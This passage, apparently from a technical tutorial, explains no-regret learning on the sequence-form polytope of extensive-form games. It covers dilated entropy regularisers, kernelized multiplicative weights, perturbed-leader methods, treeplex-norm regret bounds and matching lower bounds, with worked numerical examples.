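The solution puts 0.42 on L and 0.58 on R, with the 0.58 split into 0.44 on RU and 0.14 on RV. The new plan has a value of about 15.69 against *g*.

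In a large game these functions can have many pieces, and the algorithm has to store and merge all the points where the slope changes. For a polytope with *n* sequences and depth *d*, *Extensive-Form Game Solving via Blackwell Approachability on Treeplexes* (2024) gives a time bound of order *dn* times a logarithmic factor. Kroer gives a bound of *n* log *n*, which does not depend on *d*. The two bounds are close for shallow, bushy trees, but the first is roughly quadratic in *n* for a long chain of decisions.

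According to Farina, no linear-time method is known, and Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm found that Euclidean projection took too much computation in practice. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (2022) uses the recursive approach for related quadratic problems in which errors in different coordinates have different weights.

### Mirror descent and the regularised leader

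Euclidean distance is not the only way to keep a new plan close to the old one. Mirror descent uses a regulariser φ, a strongly convex function on the polytope, meaning that its graph curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Many papers call it a distance-generating function, because it defines a measure of distance called the Bregman divergence:

$$D(x\,\|\,x')=\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')-\langle\nabla\varphi(x'),\,x-x'\rangle .$$

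This is the gap at *x* between φ and its tangent at *x*′. Mirror descent then chooses

$$x^{t+1}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\Big\{\langle g^t,x\rangle-\tfrac1\eta D(x\,\|\,x^t)\Big\}.$$

If φ is half the squared length of *x*, the divergence is half the squared distance, and expanding the square shows that the update is projected gradient ascent.

Follow-the-regularised-leader instead uses all past payoffs at once:

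$$x^{t+1}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\Big\{\langle G^t,x\rangle-\tfrac1\eta\varphi(x)\Big\}.$$

The "leader" is the plan with the highest total payoff so far, and the penalty φ stops the learner from putting all its weight on that plan too soon.

The two methods can produce different plans. Suppose φ is half the squared length and player 1 starts with weight 0.5 on each of C and D. In the first round player 2 plays c and t, so C earns 35 more than D, and both methods move all the weight to C. In the second round player 2 plays b, and D earns 10 more than C. Mirror descent starts from the current plan and returns to 0.5 on each. The regularised leader keeps all the weight on C because C is still ahead by 25 in total.

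With a constant step size, this difference disappears for Legendre regularisers, whose slope grows without limit near the boundary of the polytope, as *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) notes. With such a regulariser, every plan the learner chooses has only positive weights, so non-negativity never restricts the maximum. The gradient of the objective must then be orthogonal to every direction that preserves consistency, which makes it a combination of the rows of *E*. For mirror descent this gives

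$$\nabla\varphi(x^{t+1})=\nabla\varphi(x^t)+\eta g^t+E^\top v^t$$

for some vector $v^t$. If the first plan minimises φ, its gradient is also a combination of the rows of *E*. Adding up the rounds gives $\nabla\varphi(x^{t+1})=\eta G^t+E^\top v$ for some *v*, which is the condition that defines the regularised leader's plan.

The choice among equivalent payoff vectors does not affect either method, because the maximiser is the same for all of them.

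### Dilated regularisers

A suitable regulariser can make the update much cheaper than a Euclidean projection. Hoda and colleagues, who introduced the term treeplex, also introduced the dilated regulariser, which combines one simplex penalty for each information set:

$$\varphi(x)=\sum_I \alpha_I\,x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\;\varphi_I\!\left(\frac{x_I}{x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}}\right).$$

Here $x_I$ lists the weights of the moves at *I*. Dividing by the parent weight turns them into behaviour probabilities, which $\varphi_I$ penalises. The numbers $\alpha_I>0$ set the relative importance of the information sets. The term is zero if the parent weight is zero.

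The most common local penalty is negative entropy, $\varphi_I(b)=\sum_m b_m\ln b_m$, which is lowest when all moves are equally likely. The main alternative is the squared Euclidean norm of $b$.

Multiplying by the parent weight keeps φ convex. Take two plans with parent weights *p* and *p*′ and move probabilities *b* and *b*′ at *I*. Their midpoint has parent weight (*p* + *p*′)/2 and move probabilities $(pb+p'b')/(p+p')$. Since $\varphi_I$ is convex,

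$$\frac{p+p'}2\,\varphi_I\!\left(\frac{pb+p'b'}{p+p'}\right)\le\frac{p\,\varphi_I(b)+p'\varphi_I(b')}2 .$$

Without the parent weight in front, the penalty might not be convex.

With negative entropy and every $\alpha_I$ equal to 1, the regulariser is called weight-one dilated entropy. For player 1 in the running example it is

$$\varphi(x)=x_L\ln x_L+x_R\ln x_R+x_C\ln x_C+x_D\ln x_D+x_{RU}\ln\frac{x_{RU}}{x_R}+x_{RV}\ln\frac{x_{RV}}{x_R}.$$

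### Solving one simplex problem at a time

To see why dilated regularisers are cheap, write each weight as $x_m=x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}b_m$, where $b_m$ is the probability of move *m* at its information set *I*. Dropping the round number from *G*, we can write the regularised leader's objective as

$$G_\varnothing+\sum_I x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\Big[\sum_{m\text{ at }I}G_m b_m-\frac{\alpha_I}{\eta}\varphi_I(b_I)\Big].$$

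If an information set has no others below it, its probabilities appear only in its own bracket, and the parent weight only scales that bracket. The best probabilities are therefore the same for every positive parent weight, and we can find them by solving a problem on one simplex.

Let $W(I)$ be the largest value of the bracket. The whole term becomes $x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}W(I)$, which is linear in the parent weight, so we can add $W(I)$ to the parent's payoff coefficient and remove *I* from the problem. Repeating this up the tree gives

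$$\hat G_m=G_m+\sum_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}W(J),\qquad W(I)=\max_{b\in\Delta}\Big\{\sum_{m\text{ at }I}\hat G_m b_m-\frac{\alpha_I}{\eta}\varphi_I(b)\Big\},$$

where Δ is the simplex over the moves at *I*. This is the bottom-up calculation of a best reply with a penalty added at each information set. As η grows, the penalty fades and $W(I)$ approaches the best-reply value $V(I)$.

For negative entropy, the simplex problem has an explicit solution. At the maximum, a small transfer of probability between two moves must leave the objective unchanged, which makes $\ln b_m$ equal to $\eta\hat G_m/\alpha_I$ plus a constant. Hence

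$$b_m=\frac{\exp(\eta\hat G_m/\alpha_I)}{\sum_{k\text{ at }I}\exp(\eta\hat G_k/\alpha_I)},\qquad W(I)=\frac{\alpha_I}{\eta}\ln\sum_{k\text{ at }I}\exp(\eta\hat G_k/\alpha_I).$$

The learner then works from the top down, setting $x_\varnothing=1$ and multiplying each parent weight by the probabilities just found. The result is the realisation plan of a behaviour strategy, so it is non-negative and consistent and needs no projection.

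In each round, the learner visits every information set once on the way up the tree and once on the way down. With entropy penalties, the work at each set is proportional to its number of moves, so a round takes time proportional to the number of sequences. Farina notes that squared-length penalties also allow linear time.

Mirror descent works the same way, because its divergence also splits into local terms:

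$$D(x\,\|\,x')=\sum_I\alpha_I\,x_{\mathrm{par}(I)}\,D_I(b_I\,\|\,b'_I),$$

where $D_I$ is the divergence defined by $\varphi_I$. With entropy penalties, the new probabilities are the old ones times an exponential factor, rescaled to sum to 1:

$$b_m^{t+1}\propto b_m^t\exp(\eta\hat g_m/\alpha_I),\qquad W(I)=\frac{\alpha_I}{\eta}\ln\sum_{m\text{ at }I}b_m^t\exp(\eta\hat g_m/\alpha_I).$$

As before, $\hat g_m$ is the payoff coefficient of *m* plus the values *W* of the information sets directly below it.

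In *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019) prove that mirror descent with such a function decomposes into a tree of smaller mirror-descent learners, one at each information set. Each learner's payoffs include a correction for what happens further down the tree. A program can therefore spread the updates over several machines, or skip updates in parts of the tree that matter little.

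They find no similar interpretation for follow-the-regularised-leader. A change in its strategy lower in the tree also changes the values it assigns to all earlier rounds, so no fixed sequence of local payoffs describes its behaviour. With dilated entropy and a constant step size, however, both methods give the same plans.

### A worked step

Suppose player 1 has seen only the payoff vector *g* and uses the regularised leader with weight-one dilated entropy. The learner starts at {U, V}, where the exponentials $e^{0.6}$ and $e^{0.2}$ sum to 3.044, so it passes the value 10 ln 3.044 = 11.13 up to R.

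| Information set | Move | Payoff coefficient | Value from below | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {U, V} | U | 6 | none | 1.822 | 0.599 |
| {U, V} | V | 2 | none | 1.221 | 0.401 |
| {L, R} | L | 2 | none | 1.221 | 0.286 |
| {L, R} | R | 0 | 11.13 | 3.044 | 0.714 |
| {C, D} | C | 12.5 | none | 3.490 | 0.544 |
| {C, D} | D | 10.75 | none | 2.930 | 0.456 |

The value 11.13 is larger than 6, the highest payoff coefficient at {U, V}, because subtracting negative entropy rewards randomisation. The expected payoff there is about 4.39, and the entropy term adds about 6.74.

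Multiplying from the top down gives RU a weight of 0.714 × 0.599 = 0.427 and RV a weight of 0.286. The new plan is

| Sequence | ∅ | L | R | C | D | RU | RV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.427 | 0.286 |

The weights satisfy all four consistency equations up to rounding, and the plan's payoff against *g* is about 15.91. With a step size of 1, player 1 would play R, and U after R, with probability of about 0.98 each, and C with probability 0.85, which is already close to the best reply.

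Before any payoffs arrive, the learner minimises φ alone. U and V then have probability 1/2 each, as do C and D, but L has probability 1/3 and R has 2/3. R is more likely because it leads to another choice, and the regulariser φ is lower when there is extra randomness there. Mirror descent starting from this plan gives the same update. At {L, R} it multiplies 1/3 by 1.221 and 2/3 by the average of 1.822 and 1.221, and after normalising, L again gets 0.286.

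The starting plan is also the average of player 1's six reduced pure plans, two of which use L.

### Multiplicative weights over reduced pure plans

Multiplicative weights is a standard method for the simplex. Here its options are the reduced pure plans. The learner starts with equal probabilities, and after each round it multiplies the probability λ(π) of each plan π by an exponential factor and rescales:

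$$\lambda^{t+1}(\pi)\propto\lambda^t(\pi)\exp\big(\eta\langle g^t,\pi\rangle\big).$$

One update with the example's payoff vector gives

| Reduced pure plan | Payoff | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, C | 15 | 4.482 | 0.156 |
| L, D | 13.25 | 3.762 | 0.131 |
| R, U, C | 19 | 6.686 | 0.232 |
| R, U, D | 17.25 | 5.613 | 0.195 |
| R, V, C | 15 | 4.482 | 0.156 |
| R, V, D | 13.25 | 3.762 | 0.131 |

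The weight of each sequence is the total probability of the plans that use it. L gets 0.286, RU gets 0.427, RV gets 0.286 and C gets 0.544. Before rounding, these weights equal those from the previous step.

The learner can compute the same result without listing the plans. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) calls its method kernelized optimistic multiplicative weights update (KOMWU). The optimistic version adds a prediction of the next payoff vector, typically the latest payoff vector, to the running total. Setting the prediction to zero gives the ordinary version described here.

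Farina (2024), in *Near-optimal learning in imperfect-information sequential games*, explains the method in terms of one number for each sequence, $\beta_\sigma=\exp(\eta G_\sigma)$. A pure plan's weights are all 0 or 1, so its exponential is a product:

$$\exp\big(\eta\langle G,\pi\rangle\big)=\prod_{\sigma:\ \pi_\sigma=1}\beta_\sigma .$$

The numbers $\beta_\sigma$ therefore determine the probability of every plan. The learner turns the products into probabilities by dividing each one by *K*, the sum of the products over all plans. *K* is a value of what Farina calls the kernel.

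The tree makes *K* easy to compute. A reduced pure plan for an information set *I* and everything below it chooses one move *m*, and then makes a separate choice for each information set directly below *m*. The sum over plans therefore factorises:

$$K_I=\sum_{m\text{ at }I}\beta_m\prod_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}K_J,\qquad K=\beta_\varnothing\prod_{I:\ \mathrm{par}(I)=\varnothing}K_I .$$

In the example, $K_{\{U,V\}}$ is 3.044, $K_{\{L,R\}}$ is 1.221 + 1 × 3.044 = 4.265, and $K_{\{C,D\}}$ is 6.420. The number for the empty sequence is $e^{0.05}=1.051$. Multiplying it by $K_{\{L,R\}}$ and $K_{\{C,D\}}$ gives *K* = 28.79, which equals the sum of the six exponentials in the table.

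To find the weight of a sequence σ, the learner sets $\beta_\sigma$ to zero and computes the sum again. This removes every plan that uses σ, so

$$x_\sigma=1-\frac{K\text{ with }\beta_\sigma=0}{K}.$$

For RU, the sum drops by 42.7%, from 28.79 to 16.49. The resulting vector is always a realisation plan because it is a weighted average of pure plans.

Repeating this for each of the *n* sequences takes *n* + 1 evaluations of the sum. Each evaluation takes linear time, so doing them separately would take quadratic time, but they share most of their intermediate results. Farina states that reusing these results lets a whole round run in linear time.

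In the earlier game with 30 openings and more than a billion pure plans, *K* is just the number for the empty sequence times the product of 30 two-term sums.

### Why multiplicative weights and dilated entropy agree

Fan and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with showing that KOMWU and mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy produce the same plans. For the versions without predictions, we can prove this by comparing the two recursions. Suppose $K_J=\exp(\eta W(J))$ for every information set *J* below *I*. Then

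$$K_I=\sum_{m\text{ at }I}\exp\Big(\eta G_m+\eta\!\!\sum_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}\!\!W(J)\Big)=\sum_{m\text{ at }I}\exp(\eta\hat G_m)=\exp\big(\eta W(I)\big),$$

so the same relation holds at *I*, and by induction throughout the tree. Among the pure plans that use the parent sequence of *I*, multiplicative weights gives those that choose *m* a share of

$$\frac{\beta_m\prod_{J:\ \mathrm{par}(J)=m}K_J}{K_I}=\frac{\exp(\eta\hat G_m)}{\sum_{k\text{ at }I}\exp(\eta\hat G_k)} .$$

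This is the behaviour probability that dilated entropy gives *m*. Both methods use the same probabilities at every information set, so they produce the same plan. Any regret bound for multiplicative weights over the pure plans therefore also applies to mirror descent with this regulariser.

The running example gives a more direct explanation. Since $x_{RU}+x_{RV}=x_R$, the terms containing $\ln x_R$ cancel in the formula for weight-one dilated entropy, leaving

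$$\varphi(x)=x_L\ln x_L+x_{RU}\ln x_{RU}+x_{RV}\ln x_{RV}+x_C\ln x_C+x_D\ln x_D .$$

Player 1's polytope is a triangular prism, and this is the negative entropy on its triangle plus the negative entropy on its line segment.

The agreement depends on the exact form of the regulariser. Doubling $\alpha_I$ at {L, R} would raise the weight of L after the worked step from 0.286 to 0.388. Adding a constant to a local penalty can also change the learner's steps. Farina's dissertation adds the logarithm of the number of moves to each local entropy to make its minimum zero. At {U, V} this constant is multiplied by $x_R$, so it acts as an extra penalty on R. The learner then starts with L and R equally likely, and its first step gives L a weight of 0.445.

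In a program, the dilated-entropy version has an advantage because it stores the logarithms $W(I)$, whereas the numbers $\beta_\sigma$ can quickly become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. For instance, if C earned 50 in each of 1,000 rounds, $\beta_C$ would be $e^{5000}$.

### Learners that need only best replies

Some learners use only a best-reply routine. The simplest is follow-the-leader, which plays a best reply to the total payoff vector $G^t$. Game theorists call it fictitious play, and *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* describes it as follow-the-regularised-leader with an infinite step size. If the routine returns a corner of the polytope, the output is automatically non-negative and consistent. But follow-the-leader then chooses pure plans predictably, so it cannot guarantee low regret.

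Follow-the-perturbed-leader fixes this by adding a random vector $Z^t$ to the total before finding the best reply:

$$x^{t+1}\in\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ \langle G^t+Z^t,\,x\rangle .$$

The idea goes back to Hannan, and Kalai and Vempala developed it for general linear problems. Each output is still a reduced pure plan, but the opponent cannot predict which one. The learner should draw new noise every round, because an opponent who observes its moves might otherwise work out the noise. The learner's expected payoff is that of its average plan over all possible draws, and this average plan also belongs to the polytope.

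Suppose the noise in one draw is 12 for L, −3 for RU, 5 for RV, −4 for C and 9 for D, with no noise on the other sequences. Adding this noise to *g* gives totals of 14, 3, 7, 8.5 and 19.75. The best reply to these totals is (L, D), which player 1 plays in the next round, although neither L nor D belongs to the best reply to *g*.

With Gumbel noise, the average plan in this example equals the plan from the worked step. A Gumbel random variable is −ln(−ln *r*), where *r* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If we add independent Gumbel variables to several scores, the probability that a given score becomes the largest is proportional to the exponential of its original value. Here we add an independent Gumbel variable, multiplied by 1/η = 10, to each of the coefficients for L, RU, RV, C and D. R has no payoff or noise of its own, so the best reply picks whichever of L, RU and RV has the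 largest noisy coefficient, and separately does the same for C and D. L, RU and RV win with probabilities proportional to $e^{0.2}$, $e^{0.6}$ and $e^{0.2}$, so the probabilities are again 0.286, 0.427 and 0.286.

The perturbed leader does not reproduce multiplicative weights in games where a move can lead to two or more further information sets of the same player. The value of such a move is the sum of several perturbed maxima, and this sum does not have a Gumbel distribution. The perturbed leader is still a valid learner in these games.

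Best replies can also replace projections. The conditional gradient method, also known as Frank–Wolfe, finds the best reply to the current slope of the objective and moves part of the way towards it. In the earlier projection problem, it starts at the worked plan, where the slope is *g* and the best reply is (R, U, C). The best step goes about 0.2 of the way there, giving weights of 0.4 for L, 0.6 for R, 0.44 for C, 0.56 for D, 0.36 for RU and 0.24 for RV. This plan earns about 15.46, compared with 15.69 for the exact projection, and further steps would bring it closer to the projection. Each step gives a feasible plan because a weighted average of plans is itself a plan.

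Best-reply methods save little work on the sequence-form polytope, because a best reply and an update with dilated entropy each take one pass up the tree and one down. The entropy update also gives the mixed plan exactly, whereas the perturbed leader gives only a random sample from its average plan, so estimating that average takes many draws. Best-reply methods are more useful for strategy sets where finding the best pure plan is easy but solving a regularised problem is not.

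## How the size of the game enters the regret bound

Regret on the order of $\sqrt T$ is the best any learner can guarantee against every opponent, so learners differ in the factor in front of $\sqrt T$. For mirror descent, this factor depends on the regulariser and on how we measure distances in the polytope.

### The mirror-descent bound

The proof uses a norm $\|\cdot\|$ to measure differences between plans, and its dual norm to measure payoff vectors:

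$$\|g\|_*=\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\langle g,v\rangle .$$

A regulariser φ is μ-strongly convex in this norm if $D(x\,\|\,x')\ge\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|x-x'\|^2$ for all plans.

Fix any plan *x*. Since $x^{t+1}$ maximises the mirror-descent objective, a small move from $x^{t+1}$ towards *x* cannot increase it. Writing out this condition and the definition of *D* gives

$$\eta\langle g^t,x-x^{t+1}\rangle\le D(x\,\|\,x^t)-D(x\,\|\,x^{t+1})-D(x^{t+1}\,\|\,x^t).$$

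The learner actually played $x^t$, not $x^{t+1}$. Let *s* be the distance between them. Replacing one with the other adds at most $\|g^t\|_*\,s$, while strong convexity makes the last divergence at least $\mu s^2/2$. Hence

$$\langle g^t,x-x^t\rangle\le\frac{D(x\,\|\,x^t)-D(x\,\|\,x^{t+1})}{\eta}+\|g^t\|_*\,s-\frac{\mu s^2}{2\eta}.$$

The last two terms together are at most $\eta\|g^t\|_*^2/(2\mu)$, whatever *s* is. When we add up the rounds, the divergences cancel except for the first and the last. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest divergence of any plan from the starting plan $x^1$, and suppose that $\|g^t\|_*\le 1$ in every round. Then

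$$R^T\le\frac{D_{\max}}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2\mu},$$

and the step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\mu D_{\max}/T}$ gives

$$R^T\le\sqrt{\frac{2D_{\max}}{\mu}\,T}.$$

The size of the game enters the regret bound only through the ratio $D_{\max}/\mu$. Multiplying φ by a constant scales both quantities by that constant, so the ratio stays the same.

### Why the norm matters

The norm appears only in the proof, but a poor choice can make the bound much too large. A smaller norm makes strong convexity easier to satisfy and so allows a larger μ. But its dual norm is larger, and the payoff vectors may have dual norm greater than 1.

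The usual norm for a simplex is the sum of the absolute coordinates, whose dual is the largest absolute coordinate. In the earlier game, where player 2 opens with one of 30 moves and player 1 picks one of two replies, two plans that reply differently to every opening are 60 apart in this norm, so the starting plan is at least 30 away from one of them. Strong convexity then gives $D_{\max}\ge\tfrac{\mu}{2}\cdot 30^2$, so the ratio $D_{\max}/\mu$ is at least 450 for every regulariser.

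Under this norm, the condition $\|g\|_*\le1$ allows payoff vectors that cannot occur in the game. For example, a vector with 1 in all 60 coordinates satisfies it but would give a plan a payoff of 30 in one round. If payoffs at the leaves lie between −1 and 1, no plan can have a payoff above 1 in a round, because each play of the game follows only one opening.

Fan and colleagues therefore define two treeplex norms, on vectors with one coordinate for each sequence after which the player has no more decisions:

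$$\|u\|_{\text{tree},1}=\max_{y}\sum_\sigma y_\sigma|u_\sigma|,\qquad \|g\|_{\text{tree},\infty}=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\sum_\sigma x_\sigma|g_\sigma|.$$

Here $y_\sigma$ is the probability that the other players and chance make the moves needed for σ, and *y* ranges over everything they could do. For player 1 in the running example, the norms are

$$\|u\|_{\text{tree},1}=\max\big(|u_L|+|u_{RU}|+|u_{RV}|,\ |u_C|+|u_D|\big),$$

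$$\|g\|_{\text{tree},\infty}=\max\big(|g_L|,|g_{RU}|,|g_{RV}|\big)+\max\big(|g_C|,|g_D|\big).$$

Fan and colleagues prove that the two norms are dual to each other on every treeplex. Every plan has length 1 in the first norm, so two plans are never more than 2 apart, however large the game. If leaf payoffs lie between −1 and 1, every possible payoff vector has length at most 1 in the second norm, because $|g_\sigma|\le y_\sigma$ and the products $x_\sigma y_\sigma$ are probabilities of different outcomes, which sum to at most 1.

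### Why the ratio is the logarithm of the number of plans

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of reduced pure plans. Fan and colleagues show that dilated entropy with all weights equal to one has $\mu\ge1$ in the first treeplex norm and $D_{\max}\le\ln|\mathcal V|$.

For strong convexity, fix some behaviour *y* of the other players and chance, and multiply each information set's entropy term by the probability that *y* allows play to get there. The logarithms of parent weights then cancel throughout the tree, leaving

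$$\varphi_y(x)=\sum_\sigma y_\sigma x_\sigma\ln x_\sigma .$$

The second derivative of $\varphi_y$ in a direction *v* is $\sum_\sigma y_\sigma v_\sigma^2/x_\sigma$. Since $\sum_\sigma y_\sigma x_\sigma=1$, this is at least $\big(\sum_\sigma y_\sigma|v_\sigma|\big)^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The full regulariser equals $\varphi_y$ plus convex entropy terms with non-negative weights, so its second derivative is at least as large. This holds for every *y*, and maximising over *y* gives the squared treeplex norm of *v* as a lower bound.

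The sum *K* from kernelised multiplicative weights gives a bound on the diameter. Before any payoffs arrive, every pure plan contributes 1 to *K*, so *K* equals $|\mathcal V|$. Since $K=\exp(\eta W)$, the minimum of the regulariser φ is $-\ln|\mathcal V|$. Its maximum is 0, at the pure plans. The learner starts at the minimum, where φ does not decrease in any feasible direction, so the divergence from the starting plan is at most $\ln|\mathcal V|$.

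With leaf payoffs between −1 and 1, the result is

$$R^T\le\sqrt{2T\ln|\mathcal V|}.$$

Multiplicative weights over the pure plans already had a bound of this order, and the earlier equivalence extends it to dilated entropy with all weights equal to one. The direct proof also allows other algorithms to use the regulariser.

Fan and colleagues compare the ratio with the ratios for two earlier regularisers, whose weights $\alpha_I$ grow with the part of the tree below each information set. In the table, *d* is the depth of the tree, *A* is the largest number of moves at any information set, and *S* is the largest number of sequences, including the empty one, that a pure plan can give weight 1.

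| Regulariser | Norm for plans | Ratio $D_{\max}/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated entropy | Sum of absolute coordinates | Order $2^d S^2\log A$ |
| Dilated global entropy | Sum of absolute coordinates | Order $S^2\log A$ |
| Weight-one dilated entropy | First treeplex norm | At most $\ln\lvert\mathcal V\rvert$ |

$\ln|\mathcal V|$ is at most of order $S\log A$, so the last row improves on the second by a factor of at least order *S*. In the game with 30 openings, $\ln|\mathcal V|=30\ln2\approx20.8$, while the minimum under the usual norm is 450.

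### The bound in numbers

Player 1 has six reduced pure plans in the running example, and ln 6 ≈ 1.79. In larger games, setting every $\beta_\sigma$ to 1 in the recursion for *K* gives the number of plans.

Payoffs in this game lie between −5 and 50. Subtracting 22.5 from all of them leaves regret unchanged and puts them between −27.5 and 27.5, so

$$R^T\le 27.5\sqrt{2T\ln 6}\approx 52\sqrt T .$$

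Average regret is at most 5.2 after 100 rounds and 0.52 after 10,000. For 10,000 rounds the best step size is about 0.0007. The step size of 0.1 in the earlier worked examples would only guarantee total regret of at most 17.9 + 37.8*T*, which is a weak guarantee because regret cannot exceed 55*T*.

The improvement is larger for Gordon's one-card poker. His regret bound for 250 hands was about 5,900, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Mirror descent with weight-one dilated entropy guarantees regret of at most about 42 for the gambler, who has 3¹³ reduced pure plans, and about 47 for the dealer, who has 4¹³.

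### Why pure plans are not independent experts

The logarithm is unavoidable for a simplex with *K* options. If an opponent sets each option's payoff to 1 or −1 by an independent coin toss in every round, every learner earns 0 on average over *T* rounds, while the best option in hindsight earns an amount of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$.

Pure plans in a sequential game share moves, so their payoffs cannot be independent. In the running example,

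$$\text{payoff}(L,C)+\text{payoff}(R,U,D)=\text{payoff}(L,D)+\text{payoff}(R,U,C)$$

in every round, whatever player 2 does. The four-round totals in the first section were 40 + 80 and 60 + 60. In the game with 30 openings, 60 numbers determine the payoffs of more than a billion plans. It was therefore unclear whether the factor $\log|\mathcal V|$ reflected a real difficulty or a weakness of the proofs.

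Fan and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2024. Let *M* be the largest number of final sequences to which a pure plan gives weight 1, and let $A_0$ be the smallest number of moves at any information set. They prove that for $T\ge M$ some opponent and payoffs force regret of order at least

$$\sqrt{T\,M\log A_0}.$$

This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant if all information sets have the same number of moves and no move leads to exactly one further information set of the same player. Otherwise a logarithmic gap can remain. For example, a chain of 1,023 decisions, each between stopping and continuing, has 1,024 reduced pure plans, so $\ln|\mathcal V|\approx6.9$, but $M\log A_0=\ln 2\approx0.7$. The gap arises because the 2024 construction makes only one move worth playing at any information set that has others below it, which discards the remaining plans.

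### The matching lower bound of 2026

Soleymani, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration*, closed the gap for every treeplex. They prove that there are universal constants *c* and *C* such that, whenever

$$T\ge C\,\ln^{14}(|\mathcal V|+1),$$

some distribution over payoff vectors makes every learner's expected regret at least $c\sqrt{T\ln|\mathcal V|}$. The opponent does not need to react to the learner.

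The construction assigns each final sequence an independent payoff of 1 or −1. When several information sets could follow the same sequence, the one the player reaches is random, with probability proportional to the logarithm of the number of plans from that set onward.

In the running example, player 1 has three plans from {L, R} onwards and two from {C, D}, so play reaches {L, R} with probability ln 3/ln 6 ≈ 0.61 and {C, D} with probability 0.39. Every plan and every learner earns 0 on average. Plans that share a choice have correlated payoffs. The correlation is 0.61 between (L, C) and (L, D), 0.39 between (L, C) and (R, U, C), and 0 between (L, C) and (R, U, D), which share no choice.

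Over many rounds, the best plan's total divided by $\sqrt T$ behaves like

$$\sqrt{0.61}\,\max(Z_1,Z_2,Z_3)+\sqrt{0.39}\,\max(Z_4,Z_5),$$

where the *Z*'s are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is about 1.01, compared with 1.27 for the maximum of six independent normal variables. This opponent therefore forces regret of about $1.01\sqrt T$, and the upper bound is $1.89\sqrt T$.

On a general treeplex, the expression contains a maximum at every information set and a weighted sum wherever several information sets follow the same sequence. The logarithmic probabilities suit the sums. Suppose two subtrees have $N_1$ and $N_2$ plans, and their expressions have means of at least $c\sqrt{\ln N_1}$ and $c\sqrt{\ln N_2}$. The weighted sum then has a mean of at least

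$$c\,\frac{\ln N_1+\ln N_2}{\sqrt{\ln N_1+\ln N_2}}=c\sqrt{\ln(N_1N_2)},$$

as required, since the combined subtree has $N_1N_2$ plans.

The maxima are harder, because the means of two random variables don't determine the mean of their maximum. Soleymani and colleagues instead look for a large set of plans that are not too strongly correlated. Writing *N* for $|\mathcal V|$, they show by induction up the tree that at most a fraction $N^{-1/4}$ of all pairs of plans have a correlation of 7/8 or more. A counting argument from graph theory then gives a set of order $N^{1/4}$ plans in which every pair has a correlation below 7/8. By Sudakov's inequality, the maximum of the corresponding normal variables has a mean of order at least $\sqrt{\ln N^{1/4}}$, which is half of $\sqrt{\ln N}$.

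The condition on *T* comes from replacing sums of coin tosses with normal variables. Ignoring the unspecified constant *C*, the threshold is about 11,000 rounds for the running example, 5 × 10⁸ for the second player in Kuhn's poker and 4 × 10¹⁷ for the dealer in one-card poker. The theorem does not cover shorter runs. Some condition is necessary because regret cannot exceed 2*T* with these payoffs, but that limit only requires *T* to be at least of order $\log|\mathcal V|$.

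The theorem also implies that, for any regulariser and any norm in which all possible payoff vectors have length at most 1, the ratio $D_{\max}/\mu$ must be at least of order $\log|\mathcal V|$. Otherwise, mirror descent would have regret below the lower bound. Weight-one dilated entropy is therefore optimal up to a constant factor.

The worst case is taken over payoffs and opponents for a given polytope, so a particular game may be easier. If chance fixes the probabilities of reaching different information sets, as a deal of cards does, a large but rarely reached subtree adds many plans but makes the game only slightly harder. For such games, Soleymani and colleagues prove a lower bound that can be smaller than $\sqrt{T\log|\mathcal V|}$.

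### Faster rates when all players learn

The hard opponent draws new random payoffs every round, so past payoffs don't help predict the next ones. In self-play, player 1's payoff vector changes only when the other players change their plans, and learners with small step sizes change their plans slowly. An optimistic learner therefore uses the latest payoff vector as a prediction of the next one.

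For the optimistic regularised leader, with a regulariser for which μ = 1, Farina and colleagues prove the bound

$$R^T\le\frac{\varphi_{\max}-\varphi_{\min}}{\eta}+\eta\sum_{t=1}^T\|g^t-g^{t-1}\|_*^2-\frac{1}{4\eta}\sum_{t=1}^T\|x^t-x^{t-1}\|^2 .$$

The first sum charges for prediction errors, and the second gives credit for the learner's own movement. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's movement causes the other's prediction errors. With leaf payoffs between −1 and 1, Fan and colleagues show that a payoff vector changes by no more, in the second treeplex norm, than the opponent's plan does in the first. When we add the two players' bounds and set η = 1/2, the credits cancel the charges. The first round has no prediction and adds at most 1, so

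$$R_1^T+R_2^T\le 2\ln|\mathcal V_1|+2\ln|\mathcal V_2|+1 .$$

Total regret stays bounded however long the players continue. Dividing this bound by the number of rounds, *T*, bounds the sum of what the players could gain by deviating from their average plans. In the running example, where each player has six reduced pure plans, this sum is at most about 225/*T*, or 0.02 after 10,000 rounds. The worst-case bounds guarantee only that it is at most 1.04 after the same number of rounds.

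An algorithm with a better guarantee can be slower in practice. Farina and colleagues found that optimistic methods converged very quickly in Kuhn's poker, but that CFR⁺ was faster in games with deeper trees, even though its guarantee, of order $1/\sqrt T$, is weaker.

In games that have more than two players or are not zero-sum, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium only if every player's regret is small. Bounding the sum of regrets is not enough, because one player's large negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) addresses this by lowering a player's step size when that player's regret becomes too negative. If each of *n* players has at most *K* options, each player's regret is then of order $n\log^2K\log T$.

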